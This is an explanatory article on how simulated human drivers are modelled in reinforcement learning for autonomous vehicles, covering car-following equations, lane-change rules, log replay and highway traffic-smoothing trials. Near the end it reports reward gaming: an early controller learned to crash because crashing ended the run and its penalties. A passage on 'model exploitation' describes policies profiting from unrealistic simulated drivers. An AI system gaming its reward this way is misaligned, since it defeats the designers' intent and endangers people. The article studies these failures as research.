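# Simulated human drivers in reinforcement learning for autonomous vehicles: how they are modelled and how realistic they must be

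## How simulated drivers shape what a driving policy learns

An autonomous car needs a rule that turns what it observes (its own speed, the lane, the vehicles nearby) into steering and acceleration. Engineers can obtain such a rule through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries actions, receives a numerical score for the results, and adjusts itself to score higher. The resulting rule is the trained policy. Nearly all of this trial and error happens in simulated traffic, where proxy drivers control the other vehicles. A proxy driver is a simulated road user that stands in for a human one while a policy is trained or tested. Fidelity is how closely proxy drivers behave like real ones in some stated respect. Researchers care about it mainly because they want transfer, which is how much of its simulated performance a policy keeps on real roads.

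Suppose a car is learning to merge from an on-ramp in simulation, and the simulated driver behind the gap in the main lane always brakes when another car starts to move in. In early attempts the learning car hesitates, runs out of ramp or clips another car. Eventually it pushes into the gap, the driver behind brakes, and the merge succeeds. This keeps working, so by the end of training the policy pushes in without hesitation. On a real ramp, some drivers brake, some have not noticed the merging car, and a few close the gap on purpose.

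In *Decision Making for Autonomous Driving in Interactive Merge Scenarios via Learning-based Prediction* (2023), simulated drivers on the main road yield by a fixed rule. Each compares its own time to the merge point with the merging car's, and if the merging car will arrive earlier by a set margin, the main-road driver treats it as the car ahead and makes room. A policy trained among such drivers could get a gap every time by arriving early enough. Training can also make a policy too timid. In *Cooperation-Aware Reinforcement Learning for Merging in Dense Traffic* (2019), a policy trained from the start in dense traffic, with some gaps under 2 metres, learned to stand still in the merge lane. This avoided collisions but made no use of other drivers' willingness to cooperate. Raising the traffic density gradually during training fixed the problem.

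### The vocabulary of reinforcement learning

The state is everything the simulator tracks at one moment, including positions, speeds and traffic lights. The action is what the car does next, such as a steering angle and an acceleration. The simulator then advances by a short time step, often a tenth of a second, and produces a new state and a single-number reward. The policy, written $\pi(a \mid s)$, gives the probability of each action $a$ in state $s$.

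A single reward says little, since a car can drive very comfortably towards a crash. The quantity to maximise is therefore the return, which Jang, Lichtlé and colleagues (2024), in *Reinforcement Learning Based Oscillation Dampening*, define in the usual way as a discounted sum over a whole drive:

$$G = r_0 + \gamma r_1 + \gamma^2 r_2 + \dots$$

The discount $\gamma$ is a number above 0 and at most 1 that makes later rewards count for less. With $\gamma = 0.99$ and ten steps a second, a reward five seconds away counts for about 60 per cent as much as an immediate one. Training searches for the policy with the highest expected return, which is the average over all possible drives.

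A real car, however, observes only part of the state, and the missing part includes other people's intentions. When merging, for example, it has to guess whether the driver behind the gap means to yield from how that driver's car moves.

### Why the trials do not take place on public roads

A policy that begins with more or less random actions learns to avoid collisions by having them. Sisask, Tampuu and Matiisen (2026) point out in *What Emerges and What Breaks in Self-Play Driving* that even a policy past that stage needs far more experience than anyone can safely collect on real roads. Their two policies, which they hope eventually to put on a car in Tartu, Estonia, trained on the equivalent of 57 and 630 years of driving.

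Those are modest amounts by current standards. In *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play*, Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues (2025) trained a policy at Apple on 1.6 billion simulated kilometres, about 9,500 years of driving. The run took under ten days on one machine with eight GPUs. At their quoted cost of less than $5 per million kilometres, it cost under $8,000.

Recordings of human driving are a safer source of real data, but they contain only what happened. A recording of a car merging into a gap cannot show how the driver behind the gap would have responded if the car had merged two seconds earlier. In a simulator, the proxy driver supplies that response.

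### The human model is part of the environment

Suppose the learning car shares the road with $N$ others. It takes action $a$, and the others take actions $u_1, \dots, u_N$. *Symphony* (2022), a work on learned agents for driving simulation, lets the next state depend on the joint action of everyone, and writes the joint policy as a product of one policy per road user. Separating the learning car from the rest gives the probability of the next state $s'$ from that car's point of view:

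$$P(s' \mid s, a) = \sum_{u_1,\dots,u_N} F(s' \mid s, a, u_1,\dots,u_N)\;\prod_{i=1}^{N} h_i(u_i \mid s)$$

The first factor, $F$, is vehicle physics. It describes where the cars end up given what every driver does with the pedals and the wheel. The second factor represents the proxy drivers, with each $h_i$ giving the probability that driver $i$ brakes, holds speed or accelerates in state $s$. The sum runs over everything the other drivers might do. In the merging scene, $h$ gives braking a probability of 1, so braking is also certain under $P$.

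The left-hand side is all that the learning algorithm ever meets. Rahmani, Rasouli and colleagues describe this arrangement in their survey *Artificial Intelligence for Modeling and Simulation of Mixed Automated and Human Traffic* (2026): methods that train a single agent treat the other agents as part of the environment's dynamics. The effect is visible in the update rule. Jang and colleagues use an algorithm from the policy-gradient family, which in its basic form changes the policy's parameters $\theta$ in the direction

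$$\nabla_\theta J = \mathbb{E}\big[\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(a \mid s)\, G\big]$$

where $J$ is the expected return. The probability of a complete drive is a long product of terms from $\pi$, $F$ and $h$. Taking the logarithm turns the product into a sum, and differentiating with respect to $\theta$ removes every term that does not contain $\theta$. With fixed proxy drivers, that leaves only $\pi$ inside the logarithm. The human model still decides which situations come up and what return follows from them, but the rule has no term for doubt about it. The braking of the driver behind the gap has the same standing as the friction of the tyres.

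Longer training therefore does not correct a wrong $h$. It brings the policy closer to the best response to the simulated drivers, whether or not they are realistic. Gaining simulated reward from errors that the simulated drivers make and real drivers do not is called model exploitation.

Errors in $F$ can also ruin transfer. Sisask and colleagues had to limit the available friction because their early agents took sharp curves at physically impossible speeds. They also multiplied each car's steering and acceleration by hidden random factors between 0.9 and 1.1. Without this variation, their policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA, a driving simulator with more complicated vehicle dynamics. Simulated camera images may also look different from real ones, but many behaviour simulators leave out sensor images and represent the world as boxes with positions and speeds. Problems with sensors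 and vehicle dynamics would exist even on an empty road, so it makes sense to treat them separately from how drivers behave.

### Where the proxy drivers come from

Some simulated drivers follow equations. The best known is the Intelligent Driver Model (IDM), which calculates a car's acceleration from its speed, its gap to the car ahead and the difference between the two cars' speeds. Other simulated drivers are models learned from recordings of human driving. The simplest way to train one is behaviour cloning, which uses supervised learning to predict the action the human took in each recorded state. In self-play, the other drivers are copies of the policy being trained, so the traffic changes as the policy does.

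In *Beyond Self-Play and Scale*, Distelzweig, Janjoš and colleagues (2026) conclude that policies trained in self-play overfit to the drivers they trained with. They tested several driving policies in 1,000 highly interactive scenes from the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic, and varied the type of driver around the car. Their score runs from 0 to 100, and a scene counts as zero if the car causes a collision, leaves the road or fails to reach its goal. A policy trained in self-play scored 59.5 among self-play drivers, 46.7 among IDM drivers and 38.8 among replayed human recordings.

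The raw drop in the self-play policy's score is weaker evidence of overfitting to its training opponents than it looks, because some of the traffic is simply harder. A rule-based planner that follows the IDM, and so had no training opponents, lost an even larger share of its much lower score across the same three kinds of traffic. The comparison with SMART, a model trained on human recordings, is stronger evidence. The self-play policy led SMART by 26 points among self-play drivers but by only about one among replayed humans. Its score fell between those two settings while SMART's rose, which difficulty alone does not explain.

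### Open loop, closed loop and log replay

A simulated drive can run in a closed loop or an open loop. *The Waymo Open Sim Agents Challenge* (Montali, Lambert and colleagues, 2023), which describes a public competition for simulated road users, gives the first as an example of a valid entry and the second as an invalid one. In a closed loop, the autonomous car and every other road user choose their next move from the current scene every tenth of a second, so each action changes what every driver sees next. Open-loop prediction sets each road user's whole eight-second path from the initial moments alone, without accounting for what the others have done since. The predicted paths can match a recording very closely, but the road users can't respond if the autonomous car does something new.

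Log replay falls between the two. The learning car chooses a new action at every step, so its own side of the loop is closed, but the other vehicles repeat their recorded paths whatever it does. In the formula, $h_i$ no longer depends on $s$. Proxy drivers that change their behaviour in response to other vehicles are called reactive. *DriverGym* (2021), an early open training environment, offered both log replay and reactive drivers.

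Replayed traffic reproduces real driving, but it stays realistic only while the learning car does roughly what the recorded car did. If the learning car merges into a gap that was empty in the recording, the replayed driver behind will drive straight through it. Montali and colleagues write that replayed agents heavily overstate the aggressiveness of real drivers, while rule-based agents such as the IDM are "overly accommodating". A policy trained among replayed cars therefore learns that nobody makes room for a merging car, whereas one trained among IDM cars learns to expect room from almost every driver.

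Replay also makes collision rates harder to interpret, because a replayed car can run into the learning car from behind. Cornelisse, Hunt and colleagues (2026), in *Human-like autonomy emerges from self-play and a pinch of human data*, therefore separately count at-fault collisions, which are those the trained policy caused. One of their policies had an overall collision rate of 2.0 per cent in replayed traffic and an at-fault rate of 0.7 per cent.

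Log replay is still used for training. *DriveMLP* (2026) rewards the car at every step by comparing its path with the one the human driver took in the recording. If the surrounding cars reacted, the human's path would no longer be a sensible reference, because the human chose it when those cars were behaving differently. This reasoning is sound, but the approach ties the policy to situations near the recorded ones, which exclude merging into a gap that the recorded driver declined.

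A simulated driver that reacts to the autonomous car does not necessarily react like a person. *ReactSim-Bench* (2026) made the car depart from its recorded behaviour and counted collisions. Log replay produced many. Learned drivers had far fewer, but still markedly more than when the car followed its recording. They had learned from recordings that did not cover the situations the altered car created.

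### Two uses, two rewards

Researchers train driving policies for two rather different purposes, and the proxy drivers matter to each in a different way.

In the first, a few automated cars smooth the traffic for everyone. Dense highway traffic forms stop-and-go waves, in which cars brake and restart for no visible reason and burn fuel doing it. Jang and colleagues trained controllers to reduce these waves for a 100-vehicle test on Interstate 24 near Nashville. In their simulator, a lead car replays a speed record from that highway, followed by an automated car and then 24 human-driven cars that run on the IDM. The reward for one of their controllers penalizes harsh acceleration, badly chosen gaps, and the energy used by the automated car and the platoon behind it. The policy can save the platoon's energy only through the way the simulated followers respond to a smoother car in front. The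 researchers chose IDM settings that produce string instability, in which a small speed disturbance grows as it passes back through a line of cars. If the simulated followers had damped the waves themselves, the controller would have had little to learn. Replaying the lead car does less harm here than it would in a merge, since drivers seldom adjust their speed for the car behind.

The second purpose is to drive one car safely to a destination. Cornelisse and colleagues use a very simple reward of +1 for reaching the goal, −1 for a collision or leaving the road, and 0 otherwise. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues add terms for keeping to the lane, obeying red lights and stop signs, and avoiding harsh acceleration. They vary the weights between simulated drivers, so that some are cautious and a few will drive against the traffic. Neither reward has a term for the burden a manoeuvre puts on others,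 so the policy is not penalised when another driver has to brake hard to let the car in, provided that driver does brake.

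## Car-following and lane-change equations

Long before researchers trained driver models on recordings, traffic engineers described drivers with short equations, and much simulated traffic still uses them. A car-following equation sets how hard a driver accelerates or brakes behind the car ahead, and a lane-change rule determines when the driver changes lanes. Rahmani and colleagues note that popular simulators such as SUMO, VISSIM and CARLA typically move the other vehicles by simple rules or by replaying recorded driving. Equations take little computation, and researchers can work out on paper what a simulated driver will do next.

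### The Intelligent Driver Model

Treiber, Hennecke and Helbing (2000), in *Congested Traffic States in Empirical Observations and Microscopic Simulations*, used the IDM to reproduce traffic jams on German motorways. Written out term by term, the model is

$$\frac{dv}{dt} = a - a\,(v/v_0)^\delta - a\,(s^*/s)^2, \qquad s^* = s_0 + vT + \frac{v\,\Delta v}{2\sqrt{ab}}$$

Here $v$ is the car's speed, $s$ is the gap from its front bumper to the car ahead, and $\Delta v$ is its speed minus that of the car ahead, which is positive when the gap is closing.

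A driver starting from a standstill on an empty road accelerates at the maximum rate $a$. The term $(v/v_0)^\delta$ reduces the acceleration as the car speeds up, until it reaches zero at the desired speed $v_0$. With an exponent of $\delta = 1$, the acceleration falls linearly with speed, while a very large $\delta$ keeps it close to $a$ until the car has almost reached $v_0$. Treiber and colleagues use $\delta = 4$.

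The term $(s^*/s)^2$ produces braking, where $s^*$ is the gap the driver wants and $s$ is the actual gap. The desired gap is the sum of the space $s_0$ that drivers leave in a standing queue, the distance $vT$ that the car covers during the time gap $T$, and extra room when the car is closing in on the one ahead.

That extra room depends on the comfortable deceleration $b$. A car at speed $v$ and distance $s$ from a stationary obstacle needs a constant deceleration of at least $v^2/(2s)$ to stop in time. An IDM driver brakes at roughly the square of this required deceleration divided by $b$. At 20 m/s and 200 m from the obstacle, the car needs 1 m/s², and with $b = 1.5$ m/s² the driver brakes at about 0.7 m/s². At 100 m, the car needs 2 m/s² and the driver brakes at about 2.7 m/s². In both cases the deceleration then moves towards $b$.

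Now take a car at 20 m/s, 40 m behind a leader at 18 m/s. The driver's desired speed is 30 m/s, with $\delta = 4$, $T = 1.5$ s, $s_0 = 2$ m, $a = 1$ m/s² and $b = 1.5$ m/s². The desired gap is

$$s^* = 2 + 20 \times 1.5 + \frac{20 \times 2}{2\sqrt{1 \times 1.5}} = 2 + 30 + 16.3 = 48.3 \text{ m}$$

and the acceleration is

$$1 \times \left[1 - \left(\tfrac{20}{30}\right)^4 - \left(\tfrac{48.3}{40}\right)^2\right] = 1 - 0.20 - 1.46 \approx -0.66 \text{ m/s}^2$$

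The driver brakes gently, and a tenth of a second later the speed is 19.93 m/s and the gap is about 39.8 m. The simulator then repeats the calculation. The speed difference of only 2 m/s accounts for a third of the desired gap. If the leader were also travelling at 20 m/s, the desired gap would be 32 m and the driver would accelerate slightly, at 0.16 m/s².

The squared term gives the wrong result when the leader is much faster. With the leader at 30 m/s, the desired gap is about −50 m. Squaring removes the minus sign, so the driver brakes at 0.74 m/s² even though the leader is pulling away. Jang and colleagues prevent this by keeping the sum of the two speed-dependent parts of $s^*$ at or above zero.

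*An Open-Source Microscopic Traffic Simulator* (Treiber and Kesting, 2010) describes another flaw, which is that IDM drivers near their desired speed leave a larger gap than $T$ implies. With the settings above, a driver following at 28 m/s settles about 90 m behind the leader, a time gap of 3.2 seconds. Treiber and Kesting say that some real drivers do leave gaps like this, but they suggest a modified equation for cruise control, where the user chooses the time gap.

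### When a line of cars amplifies a disturbance

The same parameters determine whether IDM traffic forms stop-and-go waves. *Theoretical conditions for restricting secondary jams in jam-absorption driving scenarios* (2019) quotes a textbook definition: traffic is string stable if local disturbances die out everywhere, even in arbitrarily long lines of cars. If the disturbances grow, the traffic is string unstable.

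Suppose identical cars travel at a steady speed with equal gaps, and the leader's speed begins to waver slightly at angular frequency $\omega$. For small disturbances, the follower's acceleration is a weighted sum of three deviations from the steady state. The weights are $f_s$ for the gap, $f_v$ for the follower's own speed and $f_l$ for the leader's speed. Each is a partial derivative of the car-following equation. The follower's speed then wavers at the same frequency, and the squared ratio of its swing to the leader's is

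$$|G(\omega)|^2 = \frac{f_s^2 + \omega^2 f_l^2}{(f_s - \omega^2)^2 + \omega^2 f_v^2}$$

This stays at or below 1 when $f_v^2 - f_l^2 - 2f_s + \omega^2 \ge 0$. Very slow waves, with $\omega$ close to zero, are the hardest to damp, so the condition for every frequency is

$$f_v^2 - f_l^2 \ge 2 f_s$$

*Noise-induced stop-and-go traffic dynamics* (Korbmacher, Khound and colleagues, 2025) states the same condition and also requires $f_s$ to be positive and $f_v$ negative. A strong response to the gap alone is destabilising, because to close a gap that has grown too wide, the follower has to drive faster than the leader and then brake.

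When the driver from the worked step is in slower traffic at 10 m/s, the weights are $f_s = 0.115$, $f_v = -0.654$ and $f_l = 0.474$. The table compares this driver with one who differs only in that $a = 2$ m/s².

| At 10 m/s | $a = 1$ m/s² | $a = 2$ m/s² |
|---|---|---|
| $f_v^2 - f_l^2$ | 0.202 | 0.609 |
| $2f_s$ | 0.231 | 0.462 |
| Stability condition | fails | holds |
| Change per car in a wave with a 55-second period | +0.6% | −1.7% |
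| Size of that wave after 100 cars | 1.9 times the original | 0.18 times the original |

The wave grows too little from one car to the next for anyone watching two cars to notice, but it nearly doubles over a hundred cars.

For a simplified IDM with no minimum gap and no limit on the desired speed, Korbmacher and colleagues reduce the condition to

$$\frac{v}{a}\left(1-\sqrt{\frac{a}{b}}\right) \le T$$

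Longer time gaps and stronger acceleration therefore make traffic more stable, while a larger $b$, which means later and harder braking, makes it less stable. At 20 m/s, the shortcut wrongly classes the driver with $a = 1$ as unstable, although the full stability condition is met. The shortcut leaves out the driver's tendency to return to the desired speed, which at 20 m/s is strong enough to damp the wave.

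The stability equation in *Stability of heterogeneous linear and nonlinear car-following models* (2024) implies that the ratios multiply along a line of different drivers. For the 55-second wave, one driver with $a = 2$ cancels the growth caused by between two and three drivers with $a = 1$. This is also why a few automated cars might be able to calm a whole lane.

### Noise and collisions

An unstable line of cars needs a disturbance to amplify. Identical IDM drivers who start at the same speed with the right gaps will keep that speed indefinitely. Jang and colleagues therefore add a small amount of random noise, zero on average, to each acceleration at each time step, and the instability amplifies it into waves. *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning* (2022), which includes documentation for a traffic controller, instead explains the same noise as a way to represent the randomness of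 human driving.

Noise can create stop-and-go waves even in a model that passes the stability test. Korbmacher and colleagues took a car-following model that damps small disturbances at every parameter setting, and added random errors to each driver's measurement of the gap. They simulated a well-known experiment with 22 cars on a 230-metre ring. Traffic flowed evenly when the errors were small, but changed to persistent stop-and-go waves when they were large enough. They report that noise triggers this change in the IDM only close to the boundary of instability. Realistic-looking waves are therefore weak evidence that the simulated drivers are realistic, since sluggish responses and poor judgement of distance can both produce them.

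Treiber and colleagues describe the IDM as accident-free, because its drivers respond to the speed difference as well as the gap, and brake harder than necessary in an emergency. Jang and colleagues point out that this guarantee holds only in continuous time. A simulator calculates an acceleration once per step and holds it until the next. Suppose a car is 1 m behind its leader and closing at 12 m/s. If the simulator moves both cars at their current speeds for a tenth of a second, the rear car gains 1.2 m and the two overlap before any braking takes effect. Realistic braking limits also remove the guarantee, because avoiding a collision can require decelerations that no tyre could deliver. Jang and colleagues add separate collision safeguards for this reason.

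When such crashes do happen, they are poor evidence about crashes by human drivers. Kesting, Treiber and Helbing (2008), in *Agents for Traffic Simulation*, attribute them to unstable models and to kinematics, and write that the crashes have no explanatory or predictive power.

### The MOBIL lane-change rule

MOBIL, short for "minimising overall braking induced by lane changes", reuses the car-following equation. A driver who is considering a change calculates what everyone's acceleration would be before and after it. Treiber and Kesting set out two conditions. The safety condition is

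$$\tilde a_n \ge -b_{\text{safe}}$$

and the incentive condition is

$$(\tilde a_c - a_c) + p\,\big[(\tilde a_n - a_n) + (\tilde a_o - a_o)\big] > \Delta a_{\text{th}}$$

The subscript $c$ stands for the driver who wants to change lanes, $n$ for the new follower in the target lane and $o$ for the old follower in the current lane. A tilde marks the acceleration after the change. The safety condition forbids any change that would make the new follower brake harder than $b_{\text{safe}}$. The incentive condition adds up the gains and losses in acceleration, and the threshold $\Delta a_{\text{th}}$ prevents lane changes that bring only a trivial benefit.

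The politeness factor $p$ sets how much weight the lane-change decision gives to the other two drivers. *Effects of Controller Heterogeneity on Autonomous Vehicle Traffic* (2020) describes positive values as altruism, zero as egoism and negative values as aggressiveness. According to Treiber and Kesting, most other lane-change models correspond to $p = 0$.

If the next lane is empty ahead, the car braking at 0.66 m/s² behind the slower leader could move over and accelerate at 0.80 m/s², a gain of 1.46. A car travelling at 22 m/s in that lane would then be 35 m behind it, and that car's acceleration would drop from 0.71 to −1.58, a loss of 2.29. The old follower, 36 m back at 20 m/s, would gain 0.43 from the extra space, assuming cars are 5 m long. Together the two followers would lose 1.86. With a threshold of 0.1 m/s² and a safe braking limit of 2 m/s², a driver with $p = 0$ or $p = 0.5$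 changes lane and one with $p = 1$ does not.

Under this rule, only the driver changing lane shows politeness. The driver behind the gap does not widen or close it for the other car, and reacts only once that car is ahead. Treiber and Kesting acknowledge that IDM drivers overreact to the very small gaps that cut-ins create. If a car moves in 10 m ahead of the driver from the worked step, with both travelling at 20 m/s, the equation gives an emergency-braking deceleration of 9.4 m/s². A person would more likely ease off and let the gap widen. MOBIL drivers seldom force such hard braking because the safety condition prevents it, but a trained policy need not follow MOBIL.

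### How other models differ

Simulators also use car-following models by Gipps, Krauss and Wiedemann. The Gipps and Krauss models are formulated in discrete time, and the driver chooses a speed for the next step instead of an acceleration. In the Krauss model, this speed may not exceed a safe value calculated from the distance the car needs to brake at a comfortable rate. Treiber and colleagues say both models produce realistic driving without accidents, but find that the models lose their traffic instabilities without random variation. The IDM can amplify a disturbance without any randomness in its drivers.

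Wiedemann's model divides car-following into separate regimes, and the driver responds when a change in distance or relative speed becomes large enough to notice. It is meant to be more detailed than the IDM and needs many more parameters. The commercial simulator VISSIM uses a modified version.

### Fitting the equations to real drivers

Calibration means choosing parameters so that simulated traffic matches measured traffic. With recordings of individual cars, an engineer can replay the leader's motion, compute the follower's motion from the equation, and adjust the parameters until the simulated gap stays close to the recorded one. Roadside detectors measure only flow and average speed, so with their data the engineer compares simulated and measured traffic patterns instead.

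Treiber and colleagues fed their simulation with detector data from the two ends of motorway sections up to 13 km long and checked whether the right kind of jam formed in between. It did, even though all the drivers were identical and only $T$ varied from place to place. With their value of $a$, 0.73 m/s², a car takes 45 seconds to reach 100 km/h, whereas an average car can do it in 10 to 20 seconds. They defend this as typical of everyday driving. The simulation reproduced the pattern of the jams but not the details, and in a later simulation of this kind Treiber and Kesting found that the stop-and-go waves were too short.

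Such data can leave important parameters undetermined. In steady traffic, the relation between flow and density depends on $v_0$, $T$, $s_0$ and $\delta$, but not on $a$ or $b$. The two drivers in the table above would therefore produce identical steady flows at every density, although one amplifies waves and the other damps them. Fitting only the steady flow cannot distinguish them, and the difference is crucial for a controller meant to smooth waves.

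Recordings of single cars contain more information, but only about the situations the driver met. A driver who follows at a constant 20 m/s with a desired gap of 32 m could have $s_0 = 2$ m and $T = 1.5$ s, or $s_0 = 4$ m and $T = 1.4$ s. Driving in slow traffic provides almost no information about the desired speed $v_0$, because at 10 m/s, raising $v_0$ from 30 to 40 m/s changes the acceleration by less than 0.01 m/s². Adding parameters makes it harder to determine their values. *Theoretical vs. Empirical Classification and Prediction of Congested Traffic States* (2009) warns that models with many parameters can fit the calibration data closely and still predict new data less well than simpler ones, and recommends testing each model on separate recordings.

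Fitting one average driver also removes the differences between drivers. Suppose half the drivers on a road keep a time gap of 1 second and half keep 2 seconds. At 20 m/s their desired gaps are 22 m and 42 m. An average driver with $T = 1.5$ s has a desired gap of 32 m. If a merging car needs 35 m, about half the gaps on the real road are long enough, but none in the simulation are. Kesting and colleagues give each class of driver its own parameters to avoid this.

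To measure how much variety the IDM can miss, Poudel, Li and Li (2024), in *CARL*, compared 172,000 momentary accelerations of drivers following another car on Interstate 24 with those of a simulated IDM with added noise. The real accelerations ranged out to about 3 m/s² in both directions, while the simulated ones mostly stayed within 0.5 m/s² of zero. The share of accelerations inside that narrow band differed by 24 per cent. But they used textbook parameters rather than fitting them to the highway. With $a = 1$ m/s², an IDM driver cannot accelerate harder than that except through noise, so most of the upper range was out of reach. Calibration would probably close part of the gap. They cite earlier work in which the IDM still reproduced too little variety after tuning on real data, and other work in which learned models followed cars more accurately.

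A learned driver model can also fail to reproduce human behaviour. *Formulation and validation of a car-following model based on deep reinforcement learning* (2021) placed trained followers behind a leader recorded in a driving experiment in Naples. They accelerated less than the experiment's three real followers and damped the leader's speed changes. This makes the ride comfortable, but such followers would poorly represent the drivers who produce stop-and-go waves.

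### What the equations leave out

The basic IDM driver reacts instantly, measures gaps and speeds perfectly, and is never distracted. Kesting and colleagues observed in 2008 that traditional traffic models represent drivers as rational and programmed to avoid collisions, and that there was still no general way to model weaknesses in human perception and reaction.

Reaction delay is the easiest of these to add. Several car-following models older than the IDM apply the driver's response only after a reaction time, typically about a second, and the IDM can likewise use the gap and speeds from a moment earlier. Delay also worsens string instability, so it affects whole lines of traffic as well as single cars. A crude model of inattention holds the driver's acceleration constant for a while. If a leader brakes at 4 m/s² and the driver behind takes two seconds to notice, the gap shrinks by 8 m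 and the cars are then closing at 8 m/s.

Other extensions let the parameters change during a drive. Kesting and colleagues do this to represent drivers' frustration after being stuck in a jam. Poudel and colleagues replace the equation. At short distances a small neural network imitates recorded drivers, and at longer distances the simulator draws accelerations at random to restore the missing variety.

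Negotiation is harder to add, because an IDM driver responds only to the car ahead in the same lane. It will not slow down to let a merging car in or close a gap to keep it out. In the merging study with a fixed yielding rule, the simulated drivers on the main road made room only because of that extra rule. MOBIL also leaves out preparation for a lane change, such as slowing down to line up with a gap.

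The parameters can represent some rule-breaking. A desired speed above the limit produces a speeding driver, and a very short time gap produces a tailgater, but no setting makes a driver run a red light or change lanes without looking. Engineers can script such events separately, but they need data on how often real drivers do these things to decide how often each should happen.

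## Traffic-smoothing controllers, from a ring road to 100 cars

If one steady driver can cancel the wave growth caused by two or three others, a single automated car might smooth the traffic behind it. In *Dissipation of stop-and-go waves via control of autonomous vehicles*, Stern, Cui and colleagues (2017) tested this with real drivers on a circular single-lane track 260 metres long. They spaced 21 or 22 cars evenly around it and asked the drivers to follow the car ahead as they would in rush hour. Stop-and-go waves formed in every run, although nothing on the track obstructed the traffic. After the waves had persisted for at least 45 seconds, the researchers changed how one car drove, and the waves faded. Compared with the wavy traffic, fuel consumption, measured by loggers in the cars, fell by up to 40 per cent, and throughput rose by up to 15 per cent.

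The controllers were simple rules written by hand. A car that drives at the average speed of the traffic goes as far in the same time as one that keeps speeding up and braking, but it burns less fuel and is easier for the car behind to follow smoothly. A rule called FollowerStopper holds a chosen speed and slows down only when the gap ahead becomes too short. Another rule estimates the average speed of the traffic from the car's own recent speeds. In one experiment, a trained human driver held the chosen speed instead, and this also damped the stop-and-go waves.

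The researchers told the other drivers not to overtake and to concentrate on catching up whenever a gap opened, so that they would not smooth the waves themselves. Drivers this eager to close gaps probably make stronger waves than ordinary drivers, which leaves more fuel to save. The ring also had only one lane, so nobody could move into the space in front of the controlled car.

### Learned controllers on a simulated ring

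Flow, an open-source framework, connects reinforcement learning algorithms to the traffic simulator SUMO, so researchers can train a traffic-smoothing controller instead of writing one by hand. Jang and colleagues report that on Flow's simulated ring, hand-written controllers did very well in the conditions they were designed for but poorly in others, while small neural networks trained with Flow stabilised traffic at many densities.

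They also describe a simulation of a stretch of Interstate 210 in California. A low speed limit at the far end started the waves, and string-unstable human drivers amplified them. When a trained policy controlled one car in ten, average fuel consumption fell by 25 per cent without loss of throughput. The policy's only inputs were the car's speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap between them. Although it was trained with a single speed limit, it did about as well under other limits as a FollowerStopper car that was given the limit in advance.

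These results depend on how gently the simulated humans drive. Poudel and colleagues rebuilt an earlier Flow policy on a simulated 22-car ring and let it remove the waves. They then made the IDM cars accelerate and brake in bursts, 10 to 30 per car every six minutes, with the frequency and duration taken from Interstate 24 recordings. Average traffic speed fell 31 per cent, from 4.88 to 3.35 m/s. With their own policy, which also receives a prediction of whether congestion is forming ahead, it fell 10 per cent. FollowerStopper also performed well under the disturbances, with 12.3 miles per gallon against 9.9 for the earlier policy.

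The test is probably harsher than real traffic, because at gaps above 5 metres the simulator drew the strength of each burst uniformly between −3 and 3 m/s², whereas strong accelerations were rarer than mild ones in the recordings. Even so, the test shows that a policy that removes the waves IDM drivers make can be fragile when drivers behave less smoothly.

### A one-lane simulator for Interstate 24

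The CIRCLES project, a group of American universities and partners, wanted to smooth real rush-hour traffic on Interstate 24 near Nashville. *Deploying Traffic Smoothing Cruise Controllers Learned from Trajectory Data* (Lichtle, Vinitsky and colleagues, 2022) gives two reasons for not training the controller in a full simulation of the highway, with every lane and ramp. Roadside detectors give only flow and average speed, and cameras usually cover a short piece of road, so there was too little data to check whether simulated waves grew and travelled like the real ones. A full simulation would also have had to model thousands of cars at once.

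The lead car in the simulator instead followed recordings of real driving. An instrumented car repeatedly drove a 14.5-kilometre section of road, and its westbound drives gave 60 recordings covering 8.8 hours and 772 kilometres. The waves that reached the automated car were therefore real, and only the traffic behind it depended on a human model. That traffic was five IDM cars at this stage and 24 later. The simulator ran at 2,000 steps a second.

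The instrumented car had also recorded the vehicle ahead of it, but the researchers left those traces out because they contain cut-ins, where another car moves into the gap. The frequency of cut-ins probably depends on the size of the gap, so a policy that keeps larger gaps would have met different ones, and nobody knows which. The recording drivers rarely changed lanes, so the first version of the simulator had no lane changes. For the later 100-car project, Jang and colleagues added a lane-change model based on data to check whether their controllers could handle cars cutting in and out.

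### Four cars in August 2021

The first policy that CIRCLES took from this simulator to the highway observed its own speed, the speed of the car ahead and the gap, and chose an acceleration. Its reward at each step was

$$r_t = 1 - c_0 E_t - c_1 a_t^2 - c_2 P_t$$

where $E_t$ is the fuel the automated car burns, $a_t$ is its acceleration, and $P_t$ is 1 if the gap is under 7 metres, over 120 metres or less than one second of travel, and 0 otherwise. The penalty for wide gaps was meant to discourage cut-ins. During training, the part of the algorithm that estimates future reward also received the time, the distance covered and the fuel used so far. The policy did not need this information, so it could run on a real car without it. On the road, its output passed through FollowerStopper as a safety check.

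In simulation, replacing an IDM car with the automated car improved fuel economy on congested traces by 16 per cent for that car and 10 per cent for the five followers, or about 11 per cent overall. Most of the gain came at speeds below 18 m/s, where the simulated followers were string unstable. Above that speed, they damped waves without help. The predicted saving therefore depends on the speed below which the modelled human drivers are string unstable.

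On 6 August 2021, Lichtle and colleagues made three highway runs with four automated Toyotas and seven human-driven cars in a single line. To measure the sim-to-real gap, they replayed the recorded movements of the vehicle ahead of an automated car in the simulator and had the policy follow that vehicle. They reproduced cut-ins at the recorded times, usually with the recorded gap afterwards. The simulated and real speeds matched closely, and in both cases the car stayed roughly three seconds behind its leader.

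This is good evidence that the software and the car responded as expected. It tests the human model very little, because the leader's movements came from a recording and the comparison left out the drivers behind. The road test's fuel result is also partly simulated. In the replay, the automated car's fuel economy was 8 per cent better than an IDM car's in the same position, and the simulated followers gained slightly. There was little congestion that day, and the researchers write that they would need more days of testing to show savings conclusively.

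### A controller for 100 cars

Jang and colleagues describe how the controller changed before the larger test. An early version received only penalties, for fuel and acceleration, and learned to crash because a crash ended the run and prevented further penalties. Adding a constant reward per step and a penalty for bad gaps did not stop the crashes. The third version also counted the fuel used by the 24 human-driven cars behind, looked further ahead in time and observed the leader's recent speeds. The crashes stopped, and fuel economy across the platoon rose by 20 per cent in simulation.

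It is unclear which change was responsible. In the four-car project, Lichtle and colleagues had tried counting the followers' fuel and got better results when they left it out.

The third version also kept the widest gap it could before an override made it accelerate. A wide gap is sensible in a single lane where nobody cuts in, because it lets the car absorb a slowdown without braking. The next version added a penalty that grew with the gap, and the gaps became reasonable.

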